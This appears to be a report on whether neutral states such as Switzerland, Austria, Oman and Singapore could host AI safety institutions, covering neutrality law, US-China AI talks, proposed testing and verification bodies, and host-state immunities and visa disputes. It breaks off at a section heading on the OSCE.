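# Neutral Host States and Intermediaries for AI Safety Institutions

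## What is a neutral host, and what can it offer rival states?

A neutral host is a country that lends its territory or diplomats to states that distrust each other but agree that it belongs to neither side. Switzerland is the best-known case. It hosted the League of Nations after the First World War and now hosts the European headquarters of the United Nations. In 2021 the American and Russian presidents, Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin, held a summit in Geneva. The Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA), in *Swiss Peace Mediation* (2025), counts such hosting among the country's "good offices", the diplomatic term for a third state's help in bringing parties into contact.

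Governments could use a neutral host for artificial intelligence (AI) safety institutions, which are bodies that deal with the dangers of advanced AI. Their staff might assess risks, by collecting evidence on what AI systems can do and agreeing on a common judgement, or test models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. They might verify that states are keeping an agreement, such as a limit on how large a model anyone may train, or run an exchange for incident reports, so that one government learns of an accident or a theft in another country before the same thing happens at home.

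These jobs require different things from a host. A risk assessment takes people, documents and a meeting room. Testing also takes compute, the specialized chips and processing capacity that developers use to train, run or test AI models. It may also require model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so a developer has good reason to be careful about which facilities receive them.

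### What the law of neutrality requires

The law of neutrality sets out the rights and duties of a state that stays out of a war between others. Delegates at The Hague codified it in October 1907. Their treaty on land warfare, the *Hague Convention (V) Respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (1907), applies only between its parties, and only if every belligerent is a party. In *Neutrality* (2026), the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA) regards the rules as part of customary international law, which binds states whether or not they signed the treaty.

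A neutral state must keep out of the fighting and give neither side military support, so its government may not supply arms from its own stocks. Under the convention, the belligerents may not move troops or munitions convoys across its territory, recruit there, or set up a radio station there to communicate with their forces. The neutral government must stop them from doing any of these things.

The rule on private arms sales is looser. A neutral government need not stop its companies from selling weapons, or "anything which can be of use to an army or a fleet", to either side, but any restrictions it imposes must apply equally to both. This wording dates from 1907 but would presumably cover AI chips. In return for these obligations, the neutral state's territory is inviolable, and using force to resist an intruder does not count as a hostile act.

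Switzerland applied these rules to a powerful friend after the United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. On 14 March it rejected two American requests for military overflights connected with the war and allowed three others, according to the Swiss FDFA's *Situation in the Middle East* (2026). Six days later the Swiss Federal Council, the country's government, announced in *Iran conflict* (2026) that it could not license exports of war materiel to the United States while the conflict lasted. Existing licences stayed valid because the council judged them irrelevant to the war for the time being. Israel and Iran had received no definitive licences for years, so the decision made Switzerland's treatment of the three belligerents more alike. Switzerland carried messages between Washington and Tehran throughout, including after both refusals.

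The law of neutrality has two large gaps for an AI institution. First, it applies only to wars between states, not to civil wars or military operations mandated by the UN Security Council. A break between AI powers could well take the form of a trade embargo, a round of diplomatic expulsions or a walkout from a treaty, none of which would trigger the law. Second, the 1907 convention has no article on secretariats, conferences or laboratories, so a neutral government could refuse visas to one rival's delegates without violating it. A host's obligations to an international organization come chiefly from a headquarters agreement, the treaty between the two that sets immunities, access and visas.

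A neutral government can still express opinions. Martin Pfister, the Swiss defence minister, listed the military constraints on his country in a speech in Brussels and also condemned Russia's aggression against Ukraine, according to *Swiss Defence Minister*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform.

### Neutral in law, neutral by policy, or merely acceptable

Permanent neutrality is a commitment to stay out of all wars, which both Switzerland and Austria have made. Since 1848 the Swiss constitution has required the government and parliament to safeguard neutrality as a means of protecting the country, not as a goal in itself. In September 2026 voters rejected a stricter version. Austria made its commitment in 1955. According to Austria-Forum's encyclopedia entry *Neutralität*, an Austrian delegation first signed a memorandum in Moscow promising neutrality "in the manner practised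 by Switzerland". Six months later parliament passed the *Constitutional Law on the Neutrality of Austria* (1955), in which the country declared its neutrality "of her own free will" and permanently ruled out military alliances and foreign bases. Austrian governments then followed a more active foreign policy than the Swiss model implied.

Swiss officials use the term "policy of neutrality" for everything a neutral state does beyond these duties to make its neutrality predictable and believable to others. Some states, including Oman, have such a policy without the legal commitment. In *Minister's speech on "Diplomacy – Neutrality and Influence"*, Oman's foreign minister, Badr Albusaidi (2025), named neutrality among the principles that have long guided Omani diplomacy and traced it to the way villages shared irrigation water, but he cited no legal duty. By contrast, the Congressional Research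 Service's *Oman* (2025), a briefing for American legislators, says that Oman does not formally espouse neutrality as a principle and that it lets the US military use its facilities.

Qatar also describes itself as neutral, but it is further from the Swiss model. On its *Mediation* page, Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls the country's policy "independent, neutral, and flexible". Article 7 of the *Permanent Constitution of the State of Qatar* (2025), as republished by Qatar's Government Communications Office, commits the state to the peaceful resolution of disputes through mediation and dialogue. A state can keep this commitment while taking sides in its defence arrangements. Qatar hosts thousands of American troops and has been a "major non-NATO ally" of the United States since 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Qatar* (2025).

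Singapore comes closest to non-alignment, a policy of joining neither of two rival blocs without taking on the legal duties of permanent neutrality. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said in *Transcript of Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Keynote Address* (2024) that its foreign policy "does not aim to be neutral" but to uphold principles and not take sides. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Speeches by MFA Political Office Holders during the Committee Of Supply Debate* (2026), he rejected sheltering under one dominant power and pointed out that Singapore had criticised both Russia's invasion of Ukraine and American actions in Venezuela. Singapore buys American defence equipment and keeps close ties with China.

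Unlike Austria, Norway belongs to NATO, the American-led military alliance, but it still has a long record as a go-between. In *Hallmarks of Norway's peace and conflict resolution efforts* (2025), Norway's Ministry of Foreign Affairs claims that the country is impartial as a facilitator but expressly says that it is not neutral. Norwegian diplomats even acted as facilitators in Afghanistan while Norway was a party to the conflict. But *4 Dilemmas*, a Norwegian government chapter on peace diplomacy, rules out an impartial role in Ukraine because Norway has chosen sides there.

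Norway's case shows the difference between legal neutrality, which depends on a state's commitments, and acceptability, which depends on what the rivals think of that state and can change. Oman mediated between Iran and the United States until the war began, but American officials came to see it as too close to Tehran, and Pakistan took over as the main mediator, according to the Polish institute PISM's *The impact of the Iran war on Oman* (2026). Acceptability also depends on which states are in dispute. A state that Washington and Tehran both trust may not be useful between Washington and Beijing, the pair that matters most for advanced AI.

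### Four services and the trust behind them

A third state can offer rivals a permanent seat, a meeting venue, a technical facility or the carrying of messages.

An organization with a permanent seat keeps its files, its bank accounts and its secretariat (the staff who run it between members' meetings) in the host country. Rival states must trust the host government for decades, through changes of party. The host has to admit delegates and employees from all the rivals, keep its police out of the offices, and not exploit the organization's dependence in an unrelated dispute. Almost every country already has a diplomatic mission in Geneva, a practical advantage that the Swiss FDFA stresses in *Good offices* (2026). So governments that have stopped visiting each other's capitals still have ambassadors in the same city.

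When a host provides only a venue, rival states need to trust it for just a few days. Their delegations must believe that it will admit them, protect them and keep quiet about anything it overhears. The host doesn't have to join the talks. Swiss diplomats call their role facilitation when they bring the parties together but stay out of the dialogue, and mediation when they help work out the solution. One state can also host while another facilitates, as when Oman facilitated talks in Geneva shortly before the 2026 war.

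A willing host may be unable to protect its guests. On 9 September 2025 Israel bombed a building in a residential district of Doha, Qatar's capital, to attack leaders of the Palestinian movement Hamas. The American troops in Qatar did not prevent the attack. It was the first time one major non-NATO ally of the United States had attacked another, according to a brief from the Quincy Institute, an American think tank.

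Technical facilities are rarer. Since 1997 Oman has hosted the Middle East Desalination Research Center, which brings together scientists from Israel, the West Bank and Gaza, Jordan and Qatar. After the Palestinian uprising began in 2000, Oman and Israel closed their trade offices in each other's countries and never reopened them, but the center kept operating, and Israeli and Palestinian officials sometimes met there to discuss water. This precedent is encouraging, but desalination is an easy subject because states benefit from sharing their methods. A facility that handled the weights of a leading AI model would give them a reason to steal.

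For decades, the Swiss company Crypto AG sold rigged cipher machines to governments in more than 120 states. Rodriguez recounts in *Operation RUBICON* that the American and West German intelligence services controlled the firm, and that Swiss intelligence knew by 1993 at the latest and let the operation run until 2018. Crypto AG was a private manufacturer, so the case does not directly test an international laboratory with inspectors from both sides. But its customers had taken its Swiss address as a sign of independence. Rivals who sent models to a neutral testing site would likewise have to trust the host not to copy the weights or tamper with the machines. They would also have to trust it to keep everyone else's spies out, which requires competence as much as honesty.

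A neutral state needs hardly any territory to carry messages between rivals. In the formal version of this service, a protecting power represents one country's interests in another when the two have broken off relations, as Switzerland has done for the United States in Iran since 1980. The rivals must trust the messenger to keep the exchange secret, favour neither side and add nothing of its own. Adding nothing is hard, as an account in Swissinfo, the Swiss news service, shows, because anyone who delivers a message orally can alter it. The service can also continue without an embassy. Switzerland closed its embassy in Tehran on 11 March 2026 and withdrew the ambassador, but kept the line between the American and Iranian governments open. Rivals could use such a channel to send a warning about an AI accident, but not to test a model.

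### The claim, and what would count as surviving

The central claim about neutral hosts is that a neutral location helps an institution survive a break between its members. If a body sits in Washington or Beijing, the government there can bar the other side's staff when relations collapse, and the other side may leave early for fear of this. In a third country, neither rival controls access, both can attend with less loss of face, and the host can keep talking to both. But a neutral location does not stop a member from crippling the organization by withdrawing, stopping payments, withholding data or blocking every decision.

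Testing the claim requires a standard of survival. Institutional resilience is an organization's ability to keep its rival members and continue its main tasks after their relations break down, whether through a suspension of official contact or a war. A testing body that lost China and continued with America's allies would not meet this standard, because it would have lost a rival member. Nor would one that kept both members but received no more models to test, even if it still had staff and funding. Resilience can be measured in an incident exchange by counting the reports that arrive from both sides after the break, in a risk assessment by whether experts from both sides still sign the same text, and in verification by whether inspectors still get access.

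A pause of some weeks need not count as failure if the institution resumes work while the rival states are still estranged. If work resumes only after they reconcile, the institution has depended on good relations between them rather than continuing despite the break.

Even if an institution in a neutral state clearly survived a rivalry between its members, that would not show that its location helped, since both rivals may have stayed because they needed its work. Better evidence would come from comparing it with bodies that did similar work on a rival's soil and with bodies in neutral cities that stalled.

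## Which AI safety bodies and talks have been placed or proposed in neutral states?

Neutral states have hosted many meetings about AI safety but few institutions. Officials and scientists from rival states have met in Geneva and Singapore. Permanent bodies that would test models or inspect data centres for both the United States and China have only been proposed, and most of the proposals cover powers and membership at far greater length than location.

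### Government talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold them at a meeting in California. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), officials from the White House and the State Department led the American side. China sent people from its foreign, science and industry ministries, its planning commission, its internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The Chinese co-chair, Yang Tao, ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, according to a translation of the Chinese summary in the newsletter Geopolitechs.

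Each side explained how it handles AI risks. The Americans objected to Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American "restrictions and pressure", according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*. China also wanted the United Nations to lead on AI governance. The governments published separate summaries, and neither announced an agreement. A week later, a commentary from RSIS (2024), a Singaporean school of international studies, argued that AI talks cannot be fully separated from the rest of the relationship. The Chinese complaint about restrictions supports this, since meeting in Switzerland did not keep the dispute over chips out of the talks.

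No second round followed under Biden, and the two governments returned to AI through trade talks. In May 2025, when American tariffs on most Chinese goods stood at 145%, their negotiators met in Geneva and set up a standing mechanism for economic consultations. For the rest of that year they kept meeting in third countries, in London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur. In September 2026 they met in the United States for the eighth round and held the mechanism's first dialogue on AI there, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman in the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

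Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had already agreed on new AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that worry about AI had grown in both countries after April, when the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, told a San Francisco audience that the talks would let Washington see China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities, and perhaps exploit the vulnerabilities. Beijing can presumably reason the same way, so both delegations have a motive to say little wherever they meet.

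Xi's state visit to Washington in September produced agreements to hold a regular US-China dialogue on AI, with the next round in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. Beijing confirmed both in *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

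On 10 November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments still had not announced who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

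Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It reports that Xi called for coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but doesn't mention a military agreement. Neither account mentions a session of the new dialogue. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. The leaders are due to meet next in Miami in mid-December.

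The official talks began in Geneva and then moved to the rivals' own cities. The most likely explanation is that a third country is useful while a visit to the other side would look like a concession, and is no longer needed once the leaders are visiting each other anyway. If so, today's arrangements are least tested for times when the leaders are not visiting each other, which is when a neutral host would matter most. The incident channel runs directly between two governments. If relations broke down, either could stop answering, and no third state would be responsible for keeping the channel open.

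### Open conferences in Geneva

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The General Assembly had created it a year earlier as an annual meeting for all member states and had chosen New York for 2027, so it has no permanent seat in a neutral state. Several thousand people from more than 170 countries took part, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), a Swiss agency report. The dialogue lets governments compare policies, but it has no inspection powers and its mandate excludes military AI.

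In his speech there, Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, demanded that AI be "firmly anchored" in human rights and warned of arbitrary surveillance and disinformation. He spoke for about forty governments in the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland chaired that year. China is not a member. A Chinese delegate could reasonably conclude that the host had taken a side on surveillance, although Swiss neutrality does not rule out such statements.

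Switzerland will host a separate event, the Geneva AI Summit, on 21 and 22 June 2027. It is the fifth in a series of intergovernmental AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley declaration. In Paris, China signed the final statement and the United States refused. Britain and France are both American allies, so the host's alliances did not predict which rival would sign.

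The Swiss government's two priorities for 2027 are to use AI for prosperity and progress and to ensure that its use is trustworthy and safe, according to BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the Swiss communications office. Rösti also wants developing countries to participate fully. The government's delegate for the summit is Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN, the European particle physics laboratory outside Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. Her job is to shape the programme, bring in senior participants and encourage possible initiatives. Governments, companies and researchers can join preparatory events called "Road to Geneva" before the summit.

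The Geneva summit is planned to cost nearly 6 million Swiss francs, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) and ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). La Télé also reports that sponsors are to have no influence. Rösti expects a success despite the rather small budget, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). The budget is for a conference. A laboratory able to test leading models would need far more money every year, and the published aims do not include one.

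Switzerland has one project that involves compute, the International Computation and AI Network, which gives researchers from poorer countries time on European supercomputers. The Swiss foreign ministry, the country's two federal technology institutes and several foreign partners launched it in January 2024. Its purpose is international development, so it doesn't need to hold an American or Chinese company's secrets.

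### Scientists in Singapore, Geneva and elsewhere

In April 2025 Singapore's government brought together more than a hundred AI researchers and officials from eleven countries. They came from American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, from universities including MIT and Tsinghua in Beijing, and from several governments' AI safety institutes. The meeting produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues.

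The document sorts safety research into three areas. Risk assessment covers how to measure what a model can do and how much harm it could cause. Development covers how to specify what a system should do, build it accordingly and check the result. Control covers work after release, such as monitoring a system, stopping it when it misbehaves and tracking how models and hardware spread. Bengio and colleagues argue that competitors can share some of this work, such as verification methods, without giving up an advantage, just as rival aircraft makers benefit from common safety standards.

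This research agenda is nonbinding. It did not require participants to hand over models or their governments to accept inspectors. But it shows that Chinese and American specialists could agree in writing on what to study while their governments were in a tariff war.

Singapore had several advantages as convener. ICLR, one of the field's largest academic conferences, was held there the same week, so many of the researchers were already in the city. The government has its own AI safety institute and could issue the invitations. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who helped organise the meeting, told *Wired* that Singapore gets along with both East and West. He said that because it does not expect to build the most powerful AI itself, it has an interest in getting the countries likely to do so to talk to each other. This is true of many small states, but fewer of them also have a technical agency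 that both sides' scientists take seriously.

Unofficial contacts had started earlier. *US companies and Chinese experts engaged in secret diplomacy on AI safety* (*Financial Times*, 2024) reported that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese state-backed institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023. Geneva was only a discreet venue; the Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly on Middle Eastern conflicts, arranged the meetings, and the American, British and Chinese governments knew about them.

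The best-known series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has mostly met outside neutral states. Senior Western and Chinese computer scientists held its first four meetings at Ditchley Park in England, in Beijing, in Venice and in Shanghai between October 2023 and July 2025. In Beijing they agreed on "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice they called on states to set up authorities that could register advanced models and respond to AI emergencies. Chinese scientists attended the meetings in Britain and Italy even though both countries belong to NATO. Personal trust among the scientists and Beijing's permission to travel seem to have mattered more than the host country's neutrality.

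### A seat in Shanghai

Chinese premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and his government named Shanghai as the tentative headquarters. The organization would help countries cooperate on AI development, align their rules and technical standards, and narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. Membership would be open, with particular attention to developing countries. The proposal did not include inspections or limits on training.

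Three days before Li's speech, the Trump administration published an AI strategy that promised to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Under that policy, the United States is unlikely to join an organization based in Shanghai, and any American staff would depend on China for visas. Moving the organization to Geneva would not obviously bring the United States in, because its objection is to Chinese influence over the rules. Hosting also benefits China because a government that provides the building and much of the money can get an organization going without waiting for its rival's consent.

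### Designs for a permanent body

**An agency modelled on the IAEA.** The International Atomic Energy Agency, which is based in Vienna and kept both superpowers as members through the Cold War, checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Governments declare their material, and inspectors count it, seal it and monitor it with cameras. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then all at OpenAI, proposed a similar agency for superintelligence. Any project above a certain level of capability or compute would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Tracking compute and energy use would help it find such projects. They did not specify which states would join or where the agency would be based.

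Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues proposed a milder version in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Their organization would certify countries instead of companies, checking whether each government enforces agreed safety standards on its own developers. Member states would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries or to export AI chips to those countries. Inspectors would deal mainly with regulators and would rarely need a company's model weights. The scheme excludes military AI.

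Trager and colleagues took their models from civil aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. The bodies that oversee those fields are in Montreal, London and Paris, all in NATO countries, and China is a member of each. This is decent evidence that China does not require a neutral seat to join a body when exclusion from a market would be costly. The evidence is weaker for a body that handles military secrets.

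*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues, describes an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN. CERN's site straddles the Swiss-French border, and its member states share the cost of machines that none of them would build alone. The AI Safety Project would give leading safety researchers large amounts of compute and access to advanced models. It would do research but would not verify anyone's compliance. Ho and colleagues warn that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies whose models most need them, and that the companies might refuse to share those models for security and competitive reasons. They do not settle on a host country.

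Location ought to matter most for the second difficulty, and a neutral site may make it worse. An American company that hesitates to put its model weights in a government laboratory at home has even less reason to send them to a building that Chinese scientists also enter. Some later European proposals avoid the problem by narrowing the membership. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, outlined a "CERN for AI" that European countries would lead together with trusted partners. Such a laboratory might do good work, but it would not include both rivals, so it could not keep them as members if relations broke down.

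**A scientific panel** is the only design that governments have already carried out. After the Bletchley summit, thirty countries, including China and the United States, nominated experts to advise on the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs and a secretariat in the British government supports. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its forty members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. Each year they summarise the evidence on AI's risks and benefits, excluding military uses, without recommending policies. Both bodies rely on published research and whatever companies choose to disclose, and neither verifies anything.

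In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the UN panel's members, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Basing the panel in a different country could hardly have prevented this opposition, because Washington disliked the UN itself and its agenda, even though the UN has its headquarters in New York.

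The most detailed draft agreement to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that other states could join. Members would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. Smaller runs, down to 10<sup>22</sup> operations, would need monitoring. Members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

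Verification takes up much of the draft because Scher and colleagues assume the parties do not trust each other. States would have to move any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could check how the owners use it. A technical body would track new chips from the factory onwards. The parties would also rely on interviews, whistleblowers and their own intelligence services to catch secret research.

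None of this verification depends on having a headquarters in a neutral state. Most of the chips would stay in the United States, China and their partners' countries, so inspectors would have to go there. A host such as Austria could protect the office where they write their reports, but it could not get them into a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia.

### What the different jobs would need from a host

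The designs combine jobs that a host could take on separately. One of these jobs, model testing, can be done in two ways. The developer can deliver its model's weights to the testing site, which then needs enough chips to run the model and enough security to protect the weights. Or the developer can keep the weights and let testers send questions to the model over a network. The site then needs hardly any chips, but the developer can see the questions, and the testers can't easily verify that they are testing the model the developer will release.

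A verification centre would have a narrower task, which Yonadav Shavit set out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). AI chips would occasionally store a record of the model they were training. Inspectors would collect records from a sample of chips, and the owner would provide an account of the whole training run. The inspectors would then rerun short stretches of the training on a computing cluster that both sides trust and compare the results with the records. A false account would produce a mismatch. Because the inspectors would rerun only samples, the cluster could be much smaller than the data centres being inspected. This cluster is perhaps the best candidate for a neutral site in the literature, though the host would have to obtain the chips and keep very sensitive training records safe.

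The table compares these needs. The ratings are rough judgements drawn from the designs above.

| Function | Compute | Secrecy | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | None | Moderate: delegates need privacy but can leave technical secrets at home | Entry and safe passage for delegates, for a few days at a time |
| Secretariat | Ordinary office systems | Moderate: drafts, personnel files and letters from members | Lasting residence rights and immunities for staff from every member state |
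| Incident exchange | Little: secure servers and a line that someone always answers | High: a report may describe a weakness that nobody has yet repaired | Prompt reports from both governments, which must get them from their companies |
| Model testing | High if the weights are on site, low if testers question the model remotely | Very high if the weights are on site; the test questions need protection either way | Models before their release, ideally also in versions without safeguards |
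| Verification centre | Moderate: enough to rerun samples of training | Very high: training records, code and data | Inspectors inside data centres and chip factories on the rivals' own territory |

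## What legal protection does a host state give, and how can it withhold it?

The best-known headquarters agreement is the one the United Nations and the United States signed in June 1947 for the UN's seat in New York. It works alongside a broader treaty, the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations. Switzerland and Austria make similar promises to the organizations in Geneva and Vienna. A neutral host therefore promises much the same protection as a great power, so any advantage it has must come from keeping its promises more reliably.

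### What the host promises

American police may not enter the UN's headquarters district without the Secretary-General's consent, even to deliver a summons. In return, the UN must not let the district become a refuge for people avoiding arrest. The UN's property is immune from search and confiscation. Its archives are inviolable "wherever located", so a file stays protected in a courier's bag or a rented warehouse.

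The UN is also immune from lawsuits unless it waives this immunity. A landlord with an unpaid bill might therefore be unable to sue, so the 1946 convention obliges the UN to provide some other way of settling private disputes.

The organization pays no direct taxes or customs duties, and the host may not restrict its imports and exports of goods for official use. It may send coded messages and sealed bags, and the host may not censor them. Under section 17 of the 1947 agreement, if the electricity, water or telephones fail, American authorities must treat the UN's needs as equal to those of their own essential agencies. This clause would matter much more to a computing centre than it does to an office building.

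Ordinary employees are immune only for what they say, write and do in their official capacity. A UN translator who injures someone in a car crash on holiday can be sued or prosecuted like anyone else. The immunity exists for the organization's benefit, and the Secretary-General has a duty to waive it when it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. It protects employees from the host's courts but does little against pressure from their own governments.

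Sections 11 to 13 deal with entry, the subject of most disputes. Under section 11, American authorities may not impede travel to or from the headquarters by representatives of members or recognised non-governmental organizations, UN officials, experts on UN missions, accredited journalists, or anyone else the UN invites on official business. Section 12 applies this duty regardless of relations between their governments and the United States. Section 13 requires the United States to issue any necessary visas free and as promptly as possible, but leaves it in control of entry for other purposes. It can therefore confine delegates to the area around the headquarters and expel those who abuse the right of residence through activities outside their official duties.

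Section 12 is the most valuable part of the agreement for rival states, because a duty to admit delegates that covered only friendly states would lapse just when rivals needed it.

### How Switzerland and Austria do it

Switzerland has a general law on hosting, in force since 2008. The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on the Privileges, Immunities and Facilities* (2007), usually called the Host State Act, allows the government to conclude headquarters agreements itself, after consulting the canton concerned. The Act lists thirteen kinds of eligible institution, from intergovernmental organizations to arbitration tribunals. To qualify, an institution must be non-profit, useful internationally and active in international relations, and its presence must be "of special interest to Switzerland". This last condition gives the government a good deal of discretion over whom to accept.

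An AI body would not necessarily need a founding treaty. The Act has a category for "international institutions", which must resemble an intergovernmental organization and perform governmental functions. Their recognition can be based on a UN resolution or a policy document adopted by a group of states. A joint declaration by the United States, China and a few others might therefore be enough to start a testing body in Geneva.

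International non-governmental organizations cannot receive privileges or immunities under the Act, although they may get subsidies and be allowed to hire foreign staff more easily. If AI companies set up a testing laboratory as an ordinary Swiss foundation, the police could search it with a warrant. The government can make exceptions, case by case, for other bodies that work closely with states or international organizations and are widely recognized.

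Switzerland can provide practical support, such as fifty-year interest-free building loans and additional police protection. The government can also set time limits on privileges, or revoke them if it finds abuse. Because the government itself judges whether abuse has occurred, a cautious organization would want its rights in a treaty with an arbitration clause. The Act leaves privileges under international law intact.

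Austria replaced its 1977 law on privileges with a new host-state act on 1 May 2021, according to gesetzefinden.at (2021), a legal database. In notes published by the Austrian Parliament, the act's drafters described it as a flexible instrument for attracting conferences and organizations, including non-governmental ones. This does not necessarily mean that non-governmental organizations receive the same immunities as a UN agency.

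Under a draft agreement between Austria and Interpol on a training academy, available from the Austrian Parliament, any premises used for the academy's meetings would temporarily become part of its seat if the government consented to their use. An AI body that sometimes had to work in a borrowed laboratory would want a similar clause.

### Visas in New York

In November 1988 the American secretary of state, George Shultz, refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the chairman of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), who wanted to address the UN General Assembly. Shultz cited the PLO's involvement in terrorism. The Assembly voted 154 to 2 to hold its debate on Palestine in Geneva instead, and Arafat spoke there on 13 December. Switzerland was not yet a UN member, but the UN already had a large conference centre in the city, with interpreters and immunities in place.

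This is good evidence that a neutral city can serve as a reserve venue. It is weaker evidence for basing an institution there permanently, because the UN moved only one debate, for three days, and kept its headquarters in New York. A debate is also far easier to move than a room full of servers.

In August 2025 Washington revoked the visas of about eighty Palestinian officials, including President Mahmoud Abbas. The UN General Assembly chose a simpler solution this time, voting 145 to 5 to let him speak by video (Massoud 2025, *UN General Assembly condemns US decision to ban Palestinian leaders*). Excluding an entire visiting leadership was unprecedented, according to the Toda Peace Institute's *US Bars Palestinian Delegation*, although Palestinian staff already based in New York could stay. A video link lets a barred official give a speech, but it is much less useful for an inspection or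 for a negotiation, where people bargain in corridors.

The United States again denied visas to a Palestinian delegation in 2026. The State Department's reasons included Palestinian legal action against Israel in two international courts and payments to the families of prisoners convicted of attacks on Israelis (Lee, 2026, *Trump administration again denies visas for Palestinian delegation*). The European Union's diplomatic service asked the United States to reconsider in light of its obligations as host (EEAS, *UNGA81/Palestine*).

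The American legal defence rests on a reservation that Congress added when it approved the headquarters agreement in 1947. The reservation concerned the country's right to safeguard its own security, and later administrations treated it as a power to exclude people they considered dangerous. UN lawyers rejected that reading in *Status of Headquarters* (1953), a set of papers prepared for Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld. They warned that accepting it would give Washington "unilateral authority" to revoke any of the UN's rights on security grounds. The UN's argument is stronger, because section 12 would protect little if the host alone interpreted the exception. A lawsuit against Israel also poses no obvious threat to American security, so that part of the 2026 decision looks weak even on Washington's own reading.

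A host can also weaken a delegation without barring it. In September 2026, Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, was due in New York despite the war between Iran and the United States. Iranian state media reported that the United States had refused visas to members of his delegation, including his communications team (AFP, *US refuses visas for Iran UN delegation members*, 2026). Bociurkiw wrote in *The Great UN Guest-List Purge* (2026) that Uganda's delegation, normally thirty to fifty officials, had shrunk to five. The host of an AI institution could similarly admit a rival's ambassador but refuse entry to the engineers who understand the test results.

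These refusals are few compared with the thousands of visas the United States issues. According to a United Nations meeting summary, an American delegate told the Assembly's legal committee that her government had issued 99 per cent of visas for one year's leaders' week. But the remaining one per cent can include everyone a particular rival most wants to send.

The UN's Committee on Relations with the Host Country handles such complaints. It can report to the Assembly and make recommendations, as its chair explained in a statement from Cyprus's mission to the UN (2025), but it cannot order anyone to issue a visa. In the legal committee on 6 November 2026, Malaysia's delegate argued that a host's duties should not depend on its bilateral relations. The American delegate answered that her government took its obligations seriously and urged missions to contact it with concerns, according to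 News Made Clear's *UN delegations raise concerns over US visa decisions* (2026).

### Russian delegates at the OSCE

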